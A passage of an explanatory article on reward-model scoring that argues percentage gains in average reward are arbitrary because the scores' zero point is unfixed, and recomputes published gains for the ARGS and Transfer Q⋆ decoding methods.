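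Sun and colleagues argue that there is no theoretical reason to avoid comparing responses to different prompts, and that doing so can even improve the data. Two responses to the same prompt from the same language model are often about equally good, so annotators struggle to pick the better one. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In the paper's simplified model, doubling the variance of response quality raises the share of correct choices from 67.5% to 72.5%. But people may find it odd to be asked which of two responses to different prompts is better. An annotator might choose the poem because they would rather read about goldfish than about France, and the reward model would then learn which topics people like.

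Even perfect comparisons across prompts can't determine the zero point, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that takes a series of actions from some starting state, which for a chatbot would be the prompt. If people compare complete sequences of actions, including sequences with different starting states, their comparisons determine the total reward of each sequence except for a single shared constant. Cross-prompt comparisons would therefore make it meaningful to compare mean rewards from different sets of prompts, but percentage gains would still be arbitrary because they depend on that constant.

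The constant disappears only if people can also compare a sequence with an empty one, in which the agent does nothing and earns a total reward of 0 by definition. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be to ask people whether they prefer a given response to none, a question that standard preference datasets don't include. A positive score would then mean that people usually prefer the response. That zero would be more natural than any of the conventions above, but a 20% gain would still be a change in the log-odds of people preferring the response to no response.

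## What fixes the unit of a reward score

The unit of a reward score can change as easily as its zero, but it doesn't make percentage gains meaningless, because it cancels out when the gain is calculated. If a developer doubles every score in the Paris example, the gain is still 32%.

The raw reward difference, the obvious replacement for the percentage, depends on the arbitrary unit of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the difference, for example from 0.48 to 0.96. A paper that reports a difference of 0.96 under one reward model has therefore not necessarily found a bigger improvement than a paper that reports 0.48 under another.

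In practice, the unit and the zero also tend to move together. Training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by equal amounts, so it stretches scores around the midpoint of a pair rather than around zero. Suppose further training doubles the Paris gap in this way, from 1.2 to 2.4, so that the scores become 2.7 and 0.3. The baseline still averages 1.5, but the new policy now averages 2.46, a gain of 64%. Doubling the scores would have left the gain at 32%; the rest of the change comes from the shift relative to zero. (In a real network, which uses the same weights for every prompt, the stretch would be less tidy.)

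### The unit in theory

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, those choices fix the unit of the score. Raising a response's score by 1 multiplies its odds of being preferred over another response by e, or about 2.72, and scores in any other unit would predict the wrong probabilities.

Lambert also gives an older form of the model. Each competitor has a strength p, and competitor 1 beats competitor 0 with probability p1/(p1 + p0). The reward score is the logarithm of the strength, so "20% stronger" always means a reward difference of log 1.2, or about 0.18, just as "20% higher odds" has a fixed meaning in chess.

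*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses the same curve with Elo's unit, in which a reward difference of 1 equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The paper fits separate ratings for each evaluator and each set of contestants, and warns against simply subtracting ratings from different fits, even though all are in Elo points.

### What changes the unit in practice

A reward model learns odds that depend on who compared the responses and how carefully. Sun and colleagues show that if the noise in people's judgments has scale b, they prefer a response with value v1 to one with value v0 with probability σ((v1 − v0)/b). Preference data determine only the ratio (v1 − v0)/b, so noisier annotators produce smaller reward gaps.

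*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates such noise by dividing every difference by a number called the temperature. If the temperature doubles, simulated annotators who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time do so only 75% of the time. The odds of a correct label drop from 9:1 to 3:1, and the score gap that fits those odds drops from 2.2 to 1.1, although neither option has changed.

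The length of training also affects the unit. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss on a single comparison always falls as the preferred response's lead in score grows. The loss is 0.26 at a gap of 1.2, 0.09 at 2.4 and 0.000006 at 12. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so there is usually no opposite choice by a second annotator to limit the gap. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all its scores always lowers the loss. Pairs ranked in the wrong order limit this growth, because doubling a gap of −1.2 raises the loss from 1.46 to 2.49.

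Regularization, which penalizes large weights or scores, also limits the growth. When *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* refits its ratings to estimate their uncertainty, it adds a penalty of 0.005 times the square of each rating, in log-odds units. With that penalty, a contestant whose only match was a win over the reference would be rated 3.4 instead of infinity. With ten times the penalty, the rating would be 1.6.

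Some developers use a different loss. Bareilles and colleagues list several, including IPO, which minimizes (1 − gap)² and so pulls the gap toward 1 even when it is larger. If 90% of people prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest at a gap of 2.2, and the IPO loss at 0.8.

Other developers keep the Bradley-Terry loss but subtract a margin from the score gap, so the preferred response needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues calculated that at a gap of 3, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss for two tied responses, so training keeps widening a gap that is already large. For a pair on which 90% of people agree, a margin of 1 raises the gap that minimizes the average loss from 2.2 to 3.1.

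Finally, researchers often rescale scores after training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares training runs that use different kinds of reward, whose raw values are not comparable. For each kind of reward and level of computing power, it subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1. Where available, it also reports accuracy, which doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

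Min-max normalization keeps the order of the scores, but its zero and unit depend on the lowest and highest scores. Suppose three responses score 1, 2 and 3, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. Moving from the middle response to the best one is a 100% gain. If someone adds a terrible response that scores −7, the original three become 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and the same move is a gain of 11%.

*DARC* (2026), which combines scores from several reward models, instead subtracts the average score for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the offset and the unit. But if all the candidates for a prompt are almost equally good, a trivial gap between them can look as large as an important gap for another prompt.

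### How much scores differ between reward models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies, from "love" to fragments of computer code, as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Over the tokens that the models shared, the models' mean scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and their standard deviations ranged from less than 0.04 to 3.5.

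These differences are a poor guide to how good the reward models are. Five of the ten had RewardBench scores between 92.9 and 94.3 in October 2024, yet those five include both the lowest and the highest mean. The models' token rankings were all positively correlated with one another, though often far from identical.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench and released the scores that reward models gave to its responses. The distributions of scores differed in size and shape from model to model, and few were centred on 0. These differences don't affect accuracy on the benchmark, which depends only on the order of the scores.

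The developer Skywork publishes the scores that three of its reward models give to the same two answers. The prompt is an arithmetic problem about sharing apples among three siblings. One answer gives the correct result of 3 apples each, and the other gives 4 because it divides by two people. The table also includes the standard deviation that Christian and colleagues measured for each model.

| Reward model | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap | Odds implied by the gap | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
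|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, first version | 9.2 | −17.9 | 27.1 | 570 billion to 1 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| 27 billion parameters, v0.2 | 0.6 | −8.5 | 9.1 | 8,600 to 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, v0.2 | 13.7 | −9.2 | 22.9 | 8.6 billion to 1 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

The two larger models started from the same language model and were trained on nearly the same data. For v0.2, Skywork removed 4,957 of roughly 80,000 comparisons because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The gap shrank by two thirds, while the RewardBench score rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Measured in standard deviations, the three gaps are much closer in size, which suggests that the models differ mainly in their units. This check is rough because it uses one pair of answers and takes the standard deviations from one-word responses to another prompt.

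No set of 80,000 comparisons could establish the implied odds of 570 billion to 1 that people prefer one answer over the other. Lambert and colleagues note that annotators on some older preference datasets disagree so often that accuracy tops out between 60% and 70%. If 65% of people prefer the same answer in a pair, the two scores should differ by only 0.6.

### Calibrating the unit

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common measure of this, the expected calibration error. Researchers group comparisons by the predicted probability of a choice, compare the average prediction in each group with the share of comparisons in which people made that choice, and average the differences. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a large calibration error.

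*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step for anyone who needs probabilities from a Bradley-Terry reward model. That step can be very simple. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) studies language models that score chatbot responses. For one of these models, treating the raw score differences as log-odds gave overconfident predictions, with a calibration error of 0.14. Multiplying every difference by a single number, fitted to human votes, cut the error to 0.03. The researchers left out votes on the chatbot they were evaluating, so that chatbot's results could not influence the unit.

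Calibrating two reward models in this way on the same human comparisons would put their reward differences in the same unit. This is a good argument for reporting calibrated differences, and it answers much of the objection to comparing them across papers. But the unit would still depend on who the annotators were and what kind of responses they compared. A single multiplier also can't correct a reward model that is overconfident about some topics and underconfident about others, and it doesn't set the zero point.

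Bradley-Terry scores give no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response, so *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead uses a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. One version also uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie parts of the scale to absolute quality. This makes the zero and unit of its scores easier to interpret, but the scores still depend on how the designer numbered the scale, as with any rating form.

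### Equal steps in reward are unequal steps in preference

Even a perfectly calibrated unit doesn't measure how much better a response is in the everyday sense. Starting from a tie, the first point of reward raises the chance of winning by 23 percentage points, the second by 15, the third by 7 and the fourth by 3.

Suppose we measure scores relative to a fixed reference response, and consider two improvements:

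| Chance of beating the reference | Score before | Score after | Percentage gain | Reward difference | Extra wins per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 70% | 0.41 | 0.85 | 109% | 0.44 | 100 |
| From 99% to 99.9% | 4.60 | 6.91 | 50% | 2.31 | 9 |

An improvement in win rate from 60% to 70% looks about twice as large as one from 99% to 99.9% when measured by percentage gain in reward, but only about a fifth as large when measured by reward difference. It produces eleven times as many extra wins. Averaging rewards over prompts has the same problem, because one prompt that goes from 99% to 99.9% raises the mean about as much as five prompts that go from 60% to 70%.

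Log-odds are sometimes the right measure. If losing to the reference means giving dangerous advice, raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the failures, while raising it from 60% to 70% removes only a quarter. But when comparing poems or summaries, most readers would care more about the change from 60% to 70%.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues criticize raw Bradley-Terry rewards because each additional point counts as much as the last, however good the response already is. Suppose one response has a 99.9% chance of being preferred to a reference response, and another has a 99% chance against the same reference. When the weight β on the KL penalty is 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the first response relative to the second by about 10. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish between two such good responses.

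Their solution starts from a different goal. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference response, and they want a policy that multiplies the probability of each response under π_ref by P(good)^(1/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy for any reward u multiplies those probabilities by exp(u/β) instead. The two policies match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good:

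u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. This is the log-sigmoid-centered transformation. For responses far below the reference, u rises almost as fast as r, but far above the reference it levels off just below 0. Going from 60% to 70% raises u by 0.154, while going from 99% to 99.9% raises it by only 0.009. The factor of 10 shrinks to 1.01.

A difference in u also converts naturally to a percentage. Since e^0.154 is 1.17, the 70% response is 17% more likely to beat the reference than the 60% response. Unlike a percentage gain in u, this percentage is meaningful, because probabilities have a true zero.

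The transformation also changes the result of adding scores from two reward models. In one of the paper's examples, a response beats both the helpfulness reference and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time. Another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the harmlessness reference 99% of the time. Their raw scores, measured from the references, both add up to 4.4. But if the two judgments are independent, the balanced response beats both references 81% of the time and the lopsided one only 45%. Adding the transformed scores favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

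In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, policies trained on transformed rewards won more often at a given KL divergence than policies trained on raw rewards, according to judges that had played no part in the training. However, the method needs a sensible unit. If a reward model's scores are three times too large, a response that beats the reference 70% of the time appears to beat it 93% of the time, and the transformed reward levels off too early.

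### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to score responses in the same order as their true values, because it is used to identify the better response. The sizes of the gaps between scores don't have to be right. They call this property order consistency, and any increasing transformation of the true values has it. They propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier that learns to distinguish winning responses from losing ones, and more than 12,000 experimental runs support this as a workable alternative.

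Best-of-n also keeps the same response after any increasing transformation of the scores. Normalization is sometimes unnecessary for the same reason. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then records only which response in each pair scores higher, which the rescaling can't change.

Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so its result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The log-sigmoid-centered transformation preserves the order of responses to each prompt but changes which policy is best. It can also reverse a comparison between mean rewards. Suppose a baseline scores 2 on each of two prompts, while a new method scores 0 on one and 5 on the other, with the reference at 0 on both. The new method has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2. After the transformation,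 the baseline has the higher mean, −0.13 against −0.35. Each method wins on one prompt both before and after the transformation.

A win rate based on the sign of the reward difference therefore stays the same under more transformations than any average does, but it counts a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 10. The table applies when all methods answer the same prompts and the transformation is the same for every response to a given prompt.

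| Measure | Add an offset to each prompt | Multiply every score by a positive constant | Apply any increasing transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage gain | Can change | Stays the same | Can change |
| Reward difference | Stays the same | Changes by the same factor | Can change |
| Ratio of two reward differences | Stays the same | Stays the same | Can change |
| Win rate by sign of the difference | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

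## Two published gains recomputed

Adding a constant to every reward score changes percentage gains without changing any predicted preference, and two published results show how large the effect can be. Khanov and colleagues report the mean rewards behind ARGS's 19.56% gain, so anyone can shift the zero point and recalculate it. The second result is a gain of "up to 1.45x in average reward" for a later method, Transfer Q⋆. The Transfer Q⋆ paper also includes a normalization that removes the arbitrary zero point.

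### How Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS

ARGS dates from 2024, and researchers now mostly use it as a baseline for newer decoding methods. But *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, still uses its rule to describe the whole family of methods.

Khanov and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the preferred responses, then trained a reward model on the comparisons. On validation data, the reward model scored the preferred response higher 74.58% of the time.

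For each new token, ARGS considered the 10 most probable candidates and put a weight of 1.5 on the reward. The researchers picked these settings because they gave the highest average reward on validation data. The main baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and is what ARGS becomes if the weight is 0. There were three other baselines:

- **Top-k sampling** draws at random from the 40 most probable tokens.
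- **Nucleus sampling** draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%.
- **Contrastive search** looks for probable tokens that don't repeat the earlier text.

The responses were at most 128 tokens long. The average rewards came from the same reward model that had guided ARGS, which gives ARGS an advantage over baselines that didn't use it.

They also used GPT-4 as a judge. On 300 random test prompts, it rated the ARGS response and a baseline's response from 1 to 10, for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers randomized the order of the two responses because such judges can favour one position. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the ARGS response was rated at least as high as the baseline's.

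An appendix gives mean rewards, with the fine-tuned model, of 5.732 for greedy decoding and 6.872 for ARGS. The difference of 1.140 is 19.9% of the baseline, slightly more than the 19.56% in the abstract. The abstract's figure would require an ARGS mean of 6.853, so it may come from a different setting or run. The text of the same appendix puts ARGS's lead over the best baseline, which was greedy decoding, at 18%. These discrepancies are small compared with how much the percentage can change when the reward scale's zero point is shifted.

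### The same responses with a different zero

The next table shows every score with a constant added. It also includes Khanov and colleagues' results for LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning, where greedy decoding averaged 3.981 and ARGS 5.026.

| Constant added to every score | Greedy, fine-tuned | ARGS, fine-tuned | Gain, fine-tuned | Gain, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 55.732 | 56.872 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
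| +10 | 15.732 | 16.872 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 0 (as published) | 5.732 | 6.872 | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| −5 | 0.732 | 1.872 | 156% | −103% |
| −6 | −0.268 | 0.872 | −425% | −52% |

Every row describes the same responses. The abstract could have reported a gain of 156% if the reward model's scores had been 5 points lower, or 7% if they had been 10 points higher. Shifts of this size are realistic, since the mean scores that ten public reward models gave to the same tokens spanned 47 points in the test by Christian and colleagues.

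The last two columns show another problem. ARGS seems to help the model without fine-tuning more, with a published gain of 26% against 20%. But that model's reward rises by less, 1.045 against 1.140, and its percentage is larger only because its baseline is lower. Even the order of the percentages depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding any constant above about 15.3 to all the scores makes the fine-tuned model's percentage gain larger. Percentages are sure to rank gains correctly only when the results share a baseline, and these two don't.

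Reward differences allow a more stable comparison. Fine-tuning alone raised the greedy average by 1.751 points, more than ARGS added to either model.

Khanov and colleagues also use a percentage to argue that ARGS is worth the extra time. With OPT-2.7b, a smaller language model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding to generate a response and raised reward by 6.8%, which they call a reasonable tradeoff. Time has a true zero, but the 6.8% could be 1% or 60% under an equivalent reward model, so comparing the two doesn't show whether ARGS is worth using. Measuring how often people prefer the slower response would be more useful.

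### Larger gains did not bring more wins

The percentage gains can also be compared with GPT-4's ratings, which are in the last column. The first three columns of numbers come from the published means for the fine-tuned model.

| Baseline | Baseline's mean reward | Reward difference | Percentage gain of ARGS | Win-tie rate of ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.732 | 1.140 | 19.9% | 64.33% |
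| Top-k | 5.476 | 1.396 | 25.5% | 54.33% |
| Contrastive | 5.245 | 1.627 | 31.0% | 62.00% |
| Nucleus | 5.117 | 1.755 | 34.3% | 55.33% |

ARGS had its highest win-tie rate against greedy decoding, where its percentage gain was smallest, and its second-lowest against nucleus sampling, where its gain was largest. In these comparisons, a larger percentage gain did not mean a larger improvement in quality.

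This mismatch is between the reward model's scores and the judge's verdicts, and reporting differences instead of percentages would not remove it. All four comparisons divide by the same ARGS mean, 6.872, so the reward differences are in the same order as the percentages.

Four baselines are too few to establish any trend, including an inverse relationship between reward gains and quality. With 300 prompts, each win-tie rate also has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The 2.3-point gap between greedy decoding and contrastive search could easily be due to chance. The 10-point gap between greedy decoding and top-k sampling probably isn't, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points.

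Ties make the rates harder to interpret. ARGS lost 35.67% of its comparisons with greedy decoding and 45.67% of those with top-k sampling. If 10% of comparisons in each case were ties, ARGS won more than it lost against greedy decoding (54.33%) but slightly fewer than it lost against top-k sampling (44.33%). Ties may also be more common against greedy decoding, because both methods favour the most probable tokens and may produce similar text. That would raise the win-tie rate without making ARGS any better.

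GPT-4 is also only one judge, and it may weigh qualities differently from the reward model. Khanov and colleagues also measured diversity, which is high when a response rarely repeats short sequences of words, and coherence, which is high when the response is close in meaning to the prompt. Of the five methods, greedy decoding had the lowest diversity (0.619, against 0.670 for ARGS) and contrastive search had the lowest coherence (0.470, against 0.526 for ARGS). ARGS did best against these two baselines. In one of the paper's examples, about decorating a house with Christmas lights, the greedy decoding response repeats the same question, how many strings of lights to connect, so that it appears three times in a row. GPT-4 may have penalized such faults more than the reward model did, but this is only a guess, since there are just four baselines.

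A separate experiment in the same paper shows why percentages from different reward models shouldn't be compared. It used OPT models and another preference dataset, and its baseline was a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. ARGS had an average reward of 5.98 and PPO 5.88, a gain of 1.7%. Judged by percentage alone, this would look like the paper's weakest result, but when GPT-4 compared ARGS with PPO, the win-tie rate was 72.33%, the highest in the paper.

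### What a difference of 1.140 implies

Unlike the 19.9% gain, the reward difference has an interpretation in the Bradley-Terry model. If ARGS scores 1.140 higher than greedy decoding on a prompt, the model predicts a probability of σ(1.140), or about 76%, that a person prefers the ARGS response.

But 1.140 is an average over prompts, and the figure of 76% assumes that the lead is the same on every prompt. The same average is compatible with very different results:

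| Lead of ARGS by prompt | Average lead | Average predicted preference for ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 on every prompt | 1.14 | 76% |
| 11.4 on one prompt in ten, 0 on the rest | 1.14 | 55% |
| 15.9 on one prompt in ten, −0.5 on the rest | 1.14 | 44% |
| −15.6 on one prompt in ten, 3 on the rest | 1.14 | 86% |

In the third row, people would usually prefer greedy decoding, even though ARGS has the higher average reward. The leads are extreme to make the arithmetic clear, but the problem arises whenever leads vary between prompts. To calculate the average preference, a researcher would have to apply σ to each prompt's lead and then take the mean.

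The conversion also assumes that the reward model is calibrated. The same calculation gives implied preferences of 80% against top-k sampling, 84% against contrastive search and 85% against nucleus sampling. All four figures exceed GPT-4's win-tie rates by 11 to 30 percentage points, even though those rates count every tie in favour of ARGS.

Uneven leads could explain part of this gap. The reward model may also be overconfident, or GPT-4 may have different preferences from the crowd workers. Since ARGS searched for responses with high scores from the reward model, it may have found ones that the model overrates. The published averages can't separate these explanations. Scores for each prompt would at least show how uneven the leads were.

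ARGS may still have improved on greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated the greedy response higher on only about 36% of prompts, and some of the published examples clearly favour ARGS. These ratings and examples are the evidence for an improvement, and the 19.56% gain does not add to it.

### How Transfer Q⋆ removes the zero

ARGS applies its reward model to unfinished responses, although the model learned from complete ones. *Transfer Q⋆* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having an already aligned language model write the rest of the response after each of the 10 candidate tokens. The reward model scores the complete text, and the method combines that score with the token's log-probability. This takes much more computation than ARGS, but GPT-4 rated the results as good as or better than those of ARGS on an ordinary fine-tuned model in 72% to 87% of comparisons, depending on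 which of three tasks was tested.

Chakraborty and colleagues normalize the average rewards in their charts. Let r be a method's average reward, r_SFT that of the fine-tuned starting model, and r_TQ⋆ that of Transfer Q⋆. The normalized reward is

(r − r_SFT) / (r_TQ⋆ − r_SFT).

The starting model therefore always scores 0 and Transfer Q⋆ always scores 1. A method that scores 0.6 has covered 60% of the distance between them.

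The normalized reward is a ratio of two reward differences, so offsets cancel in the subtractions and the unit cancels in the division, as long as all the methods answer the same prompts. This improves on the usual percentage because anyone with an equivalent reward model would get the same number.

The percentage gain still depends on which reference is set to zero. Suppose we rescale the ARGS results in the same way, so that greedy decoding on LLaMA-7B before fine-tuning scores 0 and ARGS on the fine-tuned model scores 1. Greedy decoding on the fine-tuned model then scores 1.751/2.891, or 0.61, and ARGS scores 1.65 times as much. If nucleus sampling on the fine-tuned model is the zero instead, ARGS scores 2.85 times as much as greedy decoding. The gain that Khanov and colleagues put at 19.56% could thus be reported as 65% or 185%. Both figures are meaningful, but only if the reader knows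 which reference each one uses.

The normalization also hides the size of the improvement. Suppose the starting model, another method and Transfer Q⋆ average 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 on one task, and 2, 4 and 6 on another. The normalized rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 on both tasks, so a chart would show the same bars for each. If the lead within each task is the same on every prompt, the predicted preference for Transfer Q⋆ over the starting model is 50.5% on the first task and 98% on the second.

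Transfer Q⋆ marks the top of the scale, so improving it lowers the normalized rewards of other methods that beat the starting model, even though their responses haven't changed. Comparing normalized rewards from two papers therefore requires the raw averages too.

### What "1.45x" refers to

The headline claim compares Transfer Q⋆ with controlled decoding, an earlier method that estimates the final reward from the starting model's own completions. The claim could refer to a ratio of raw average rewards, which is an ordinary gain of 45%, or to a ratio of normalized rewards, which means Transfer Q⋆'s lead over the starting model is 1.45 times controlled decoding's lead. The following example uses invented averages to show the difference.

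| Constant added to every score | Starting model | Controlled decoding | Transfer Q⋆ | Ratio of raw averages | Ratio of normalized rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| +10 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| −3 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.45 |

The paper doesn't make clear which meaning is right. It defines average reward as the plain mean of the scores, which suggests a raw ratio, but its charts comparing methods show normalized averages, so the figure may be based on those instead. Chakraborty and colleagues repeat the figure without clarifying it in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

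If the ratio is raw, it has the same defect as the ARGS percentage. If it is normalized, controlled decoding's gain over the starting model was about 69% of Transfer Q⋆'s, but Transfer Q⋆'s gain could be a fraction of a point or several points. "Up to" also means that 1.45 is the best result among several tasks.

The baseline is also uncertain, because the code for controlled decoding was not available. Chakraborty and colleagues instead compared their method with an approximate version that left out a trained component. A weak baseline can greatly inflate a ratio of leads. If Transfer Q⋆ leads the starting model by 0.5 points and controlled decoding leads the starting model by 0.25, the ratio is 2. If controlled decoding leads by only 0.02, the ratio is 25. If controlled decoding is no better than the starting model, the ratio is undefined or negative.

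*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports average rewards. In two tests with Llama3-8B-Instruct, controlled decoding did not improve on the starting model, and varying the reward model, the reward's strength and the amount of training data did not help. The paper left controlled decoding out of its main results for those tests.

The GPT-4 comparison is easier to interpret. On three tasks, Transfer Q⋆ won or tied 66.67%, 65.34% and 67.34% of comparisons with the approximate version of controlled decoding. These rates include ties, but they have a true zero and don't depend on the reward model's scale.

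### A similar claim from 2025

*Collab*, a later paper with the same first author as Transfer Q⋆, describes a method that switches between several language models from token to token. Its abstract makes a similar claim, reporting an improvement of "up to 1.56x in average reward" over the best existing decoding strategy and a win-tie rate of 71.89%. Its main chart also shows normalized averages, and the abstract doesn't specify whether the 1.56 is a ratio of raw or normalized rewards.

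Although the single-model baselines in *Collab* use Transfer Q⋆ for decoding, multiplying the two headline figures does not show that *Collab*'s method achieves up to 2.26 times the average reward of controlled decoding. Ratios of lengths or running times can be multiplied in this way if both papers measure the same middle item. Here, the product has no meaning under either reading of the figures, because the two papers use different reward models and tasks for many of their tests, and normalization would give each test its own zero.

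*Collab*'s win-tie rates also vary much more than the abstract suggests, from 50.00% to 73.75% across seven tests and three baselines. The lowest rate is against best-of-n sampling on one test, where *Collab*'s method lost half of the comparisons and so won no more often than it lost.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding*, a recent paper on decoding, reports average rewards from its separate reward model instead of relying on such ratios. It also uses that model to compare responses prompt by prompt and calculate a win rate, and it tests the method with AlpacaEval, an external evaluation in which a language model judges the responses. Readers can check whether a higher average comes with more wins, which they can't do from the headline ratios for Transfer Q⋆ and *Collab* alone.

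## Percentages on single prompts and selected results

The published gains for ARGS and Transfer Q⋆ come from averages over many prompts. A researcher can also calculate a percentage for a single prompt by dividing the rise in reward score by the baseline's score on that prompt. This percentage is even less informative, because every prompt has its own arbitrary offset and a single score is near or below zero much more often than an average is.

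### One improvement, five percentages

Suppose a new method raises the reward score by exactly 0.5 on each of five prompts.

| Prompt | Baseline score | New score | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 500% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −100% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 6.25% |

If the reward model is calibrated, people prefer the new response 62% of the time on each of these prompts. But the percentage changes in score range from −100% to 500%, and the −100% is for a prompt where the new response is better.

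The average of the five percentages is 89% and their median is 12.5%. The mean score rises from 2.72 to 3.22, a gain of 18%. The average percentage also depends on how the prompt with the negative baseline is handled. Dividing by 0.5 instead of −0.5 raises the average to 129%, and leaving that prompt out raises it to 136%.

To see why the average percentage differs so much from the gain in the mean score, write b_i for the baseline's score on prompt i and d_i for the improvement. Then, for n prompts,

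average of the percentages = (100/n) × Σ (d_i / b_i),

percentage gain of the mean score = 100 × (Σ d_i) / (Σ b_i).

Averaging the percentages weights each improvement by 1/b_i, so prompt 1 counts 80 times as much as prompt 5, and prompt 2 counts against the method. These weights don't reflect how much each prompt matters, because b_i includes the arbitrary offset C(x). The percentage gain in the mean score weights all improvements equally and has only one arbitrary denominator.

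The next table adds the same constant to all ten scores.

| Constant added to every score | Average of the percentages | Median percentage | Gain of the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 0 | 89% | 12.5% | 18% |
| −0.09 | 992% | 12.8% | 19% |
| −0.11 | −1,007% | 6.3% | 19% |

Between the last two rows, the scores shift by only 0.02. This moves prompt 1's baseline from just above zero to just below it, which changes the average percentage by about 2,000 points.

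Averaging single-prompt percentages can also put methods in the wrong order, even if every baseline score is positive. Percentage gains in mean score rank methods correctly when they share a baseline with a positive mean. Suppose the baseline scores 0.1 on one prompt and 4 on another. Method A gains 0.5 on the first prompt and nothing on the second, while method B gains nothing on the first and 2 on the second. The average percentage gain is 250% for A and 25% for B, although B's mean reward rises four times as much. Adding an offset of 3.9 to the first prompt's scores changes the averages to 6.25% for A and 25% for B, which puts B ahead.

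The average percentage doesn't converge as more prompts are added. Suppose baseline scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the method again adds 0.5 to every score. Among 100 prompts, the baseline score nearest to zero is typically about 0.09 away from it. The percentage change for that prompt is about 540%, positive or negative, which moves the average by about 5 points. Among 10,000 prompts, the nearest score is typically about 0.0009 away from zero, and the resulting change of about 54,000% also moves the average by about 5 points.

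### What reinforcement learning researchers do about outliers

Researchers who test game-playing programs have long had a similar problem, because raw scores in different video games are not comparable. They usually rescale each game's scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Like the normalized rewards for Transfer Q⋆, the rescaled scores don't depend on where a game's scoring starts, but they can still be huge if the human scores only slightly higher than random play.

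Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined scores on 55 games, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Two programs scored above 50 on one game, James Bond. A program that scored 50 on that game and played the other 54 no better than at random would average 0.9, close to human level. On another set of games, researchers often divided each score by the score of PPO, the algorithm that most of the newer methods build on. A small fraction of the games then largely determined the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommended rescaling by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

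Uneven weights also appear in benchmarks whose scores have a true zero. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a test in which AI systems try to make software faster. It combines 498 results with a harmonic mean, which weights each task by one over its score. The ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, depending on the system, and in one case a single task carried 33.6%. The researchers consider it reasonable to penalize severe slowdowns. A score near zero on that test does indicate a severe slowdown, but a reward score near zero needn't mean that anything is wrong with the response.

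*Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports improvements of 36.1% and 83.0% over two prompting methods. Each figure averages the relative changes across 19 combinations of model and benchmark, and the paper warns that a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. Readers can at least look up which baselines were small, and a small score on these benchmarks means poor performance.

Several repairs are available for averages of ratios, but they don't rescue percentages of reward:

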